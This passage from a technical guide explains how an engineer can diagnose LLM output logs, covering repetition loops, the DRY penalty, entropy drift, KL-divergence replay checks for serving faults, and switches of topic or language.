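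Treating Log 3 as a loop could damage a good answer. DRY is a repetition penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the repeated text. When Chen and Wang asked two models to repeat text word for word, DRY cut the success rate from above 90 percent to about 10 percent. In tasks that required the same note in every record, the models inserted extra spaces into later copies, which avoided the penalty. In one mathematics problem, Qwen3-4B derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer.

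DRY can also miss real loops. To protect formatting, it doesn't match text across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, so the penalty stays small when a loop consists of short fields or lines. Chen and Wang added a second penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, the number of loops that reached the token limit fell from 150 to zero. The second penalty didn't restore the models' ability to repeat text on request.

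### Logs 5 and 6: the model or the software

In Log 5, entropy climbs steadily from 1.5 to 4.5 bits, equivalent to going from about 3 equally likely tokens to 23. The mean surprisal is 3.05 bits, which exceeds the mean entropy of 3.0 bits by 0.05. The recorded variances give a standard deviation of 0.15 bits, so the excess is only 0.3 standard deviations. The excess-surprisal test would classify this output as healthy, and averaging over the whole log would hide the continuing rise in entropy.

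Replay gives a divergence of 0.001 bits per token, so the served probabilities are what the model should have given. Healthy outputs from similar prompts stay near 1.5 bits throughout, so this output appears to have drifted. A different model can provide a further check. Farid classed GPT-2's text as incoherent if its average surprisal under Qwen2.5-0.5B was higher than that of 90 percent of human passages.

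Entropy passes 2 bits at about token 67, so the engineer should regenerate from before that point. If several new attempts also drift, lowering the temperature slightly or adding some truncation may help, but too much of either could cause repetition instead. In Farid's tests, the share of GPT-2 outputs that were coherent peaked at 82 percent with a temperature of 0.8, and was below 25 percent at both 0.6 and 0.9.

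Log 6 looks healthy until the engineer replays it. The KL divergence from the served distribution to the trusted copy's is 0.8 bits per token, 800 times the floor. Over 400 tokens that is 320 bits, compared with 0.4 bits for two correct copies. As a cross-check, the log-loss identity implies that the tokens' mean surprisal under the trusted copy should be about 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 bits. If the replay gives a value near 1.5 instead, the KL calculation is probably wrong.

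A divergence this large rules out some harmless explanations. Lu and Ni measured a divergence of only 0.068 bits per token after reducing Mistral's weights to 4 bits. Different batch sizes are also an unlikely cause, since *MarginGate* (2026) reports that they rarely changed the tokens chosen under greedy decoding.

Before blaming the server, the engineer should confirm that both copies received the same prompt tokens, including any system message. If the prompts match, the engineer should take the server out of service, keep the log and replay the same tokens on other servers. If only one server's predictions differ from the trusted copy's, the fault is probably in that server's hardware or configuration. If all the servers' predictions differ from the trusted copy's, the engineer should suspect the software the servers share, or the trusted copy.

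### A loop that ends by itself

If a 12-token line appears six times in a row and the output then moves on, the task may have required the repetition, or the model may have entered a loop and left it by chance. Test-set labels may not distinguish these cases, because some, such as those of De Negri and colleagues, mark an output as healthy if its loop ends.

Some loops end without help. Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B each write 360 tables, lists and other structured texts with default settings. Qwen looped in 75 of them, and 16 of those loops ended before the token limit. Llama looped in 58, and 4 of those loops ended before the limit.

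The chance of escaping a loop varies widely between models. After 200 repetitions, when sampling without truncation, the median chance of leaving during the next copy ranged from 10 percent for Llama-3.2-3B to about 0.016 percent for Qwen3-8B. Farid found that loops in GPT-2 and Pythia became harder to leave over the first few rounds, and then the difficulty levelled off. Such a loop will eventually end if the software samples without truncation, but the output may reach the token limit first.

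The surprisal of the token that ended the repetition helps to distinguish requested repetition from a loop. If the user asked for six copies, the model should assign a high probability to stopping after the sixth. The token that ends the repetition might then have a probability of 0.9 and a surprisal of 0.15 bits. In a loop where each copy has a total surprisal of 0.1 bits, the chance of leaving during the next copy is 6.7 percent, so the token that ends the loop has a surprisal of at least 3.9 bits.

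The engineer can also generate 50 continuations from the end of the second copy. If the task calls for six copies, nearly all the continuations should stop at six. If the model is stuck in a loop with the probabilities above, the stopping points will vary widely, and about a quarter of the continuations will repeat the line at least 20 more times.

The text after the repetition also matters, because a model can stop repeating exact words without making progress. Farid gave 18 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, at a temperature of 0.2. No output contained an exact loop, but 13 reached the token limit because the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words.

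### A change of topic or language

In another log, entropy averages 1.5 bits over 200 tokens of English, then 2.6 bits over the next 200, after the answer switches to Welsh. The model's predictions may simply be less certain in Welsh, even though the second half looks like drift when compared with healthy English outputs.

Healthy Welsh outputs from the same model would be the most useful additional data. For a change of topic or format, such as from prose to code, the most useful data would be the model's healthy outputs on the new topic or in the new format. Cao and colleagues measured topic and format changes separately.

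The shape of the rise also matters. Four 50-token windows with entropies of 2.5, 2.7, 2.6 and 2.6 bits suggest a new stable level, while 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.2 suggest continuing drift, even though both sets average 2.6 bits. Windows this short are noisy, so the engineer should let the output run for several hundred more tokens before deciding.

The surprisal of the first Welsh token can show whether the switch itself was a fault. If it is 0.3 bits under both the served model and the trusted copy, the model gave the change of language a high probability. If it is 15 bits under both, the sampler drew a very rare token, and the text after it needs the same scrutiny as in Log 1. A surprisal of 2 bits in the served log and 15 under the trusted copy would point to a serving fault like the one that put Thai characters into Claude's English answers.

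If there are no healthy Welsh outputs to compare with, the engineer can generate 20 continuations from the point of the switch. If entropy levels off near 2.6 bits in most of them, that is probably the model's usual level for this text. If it keeps rising in all of them, someone who reads Welsh will have to judge whether the text still makes sense.
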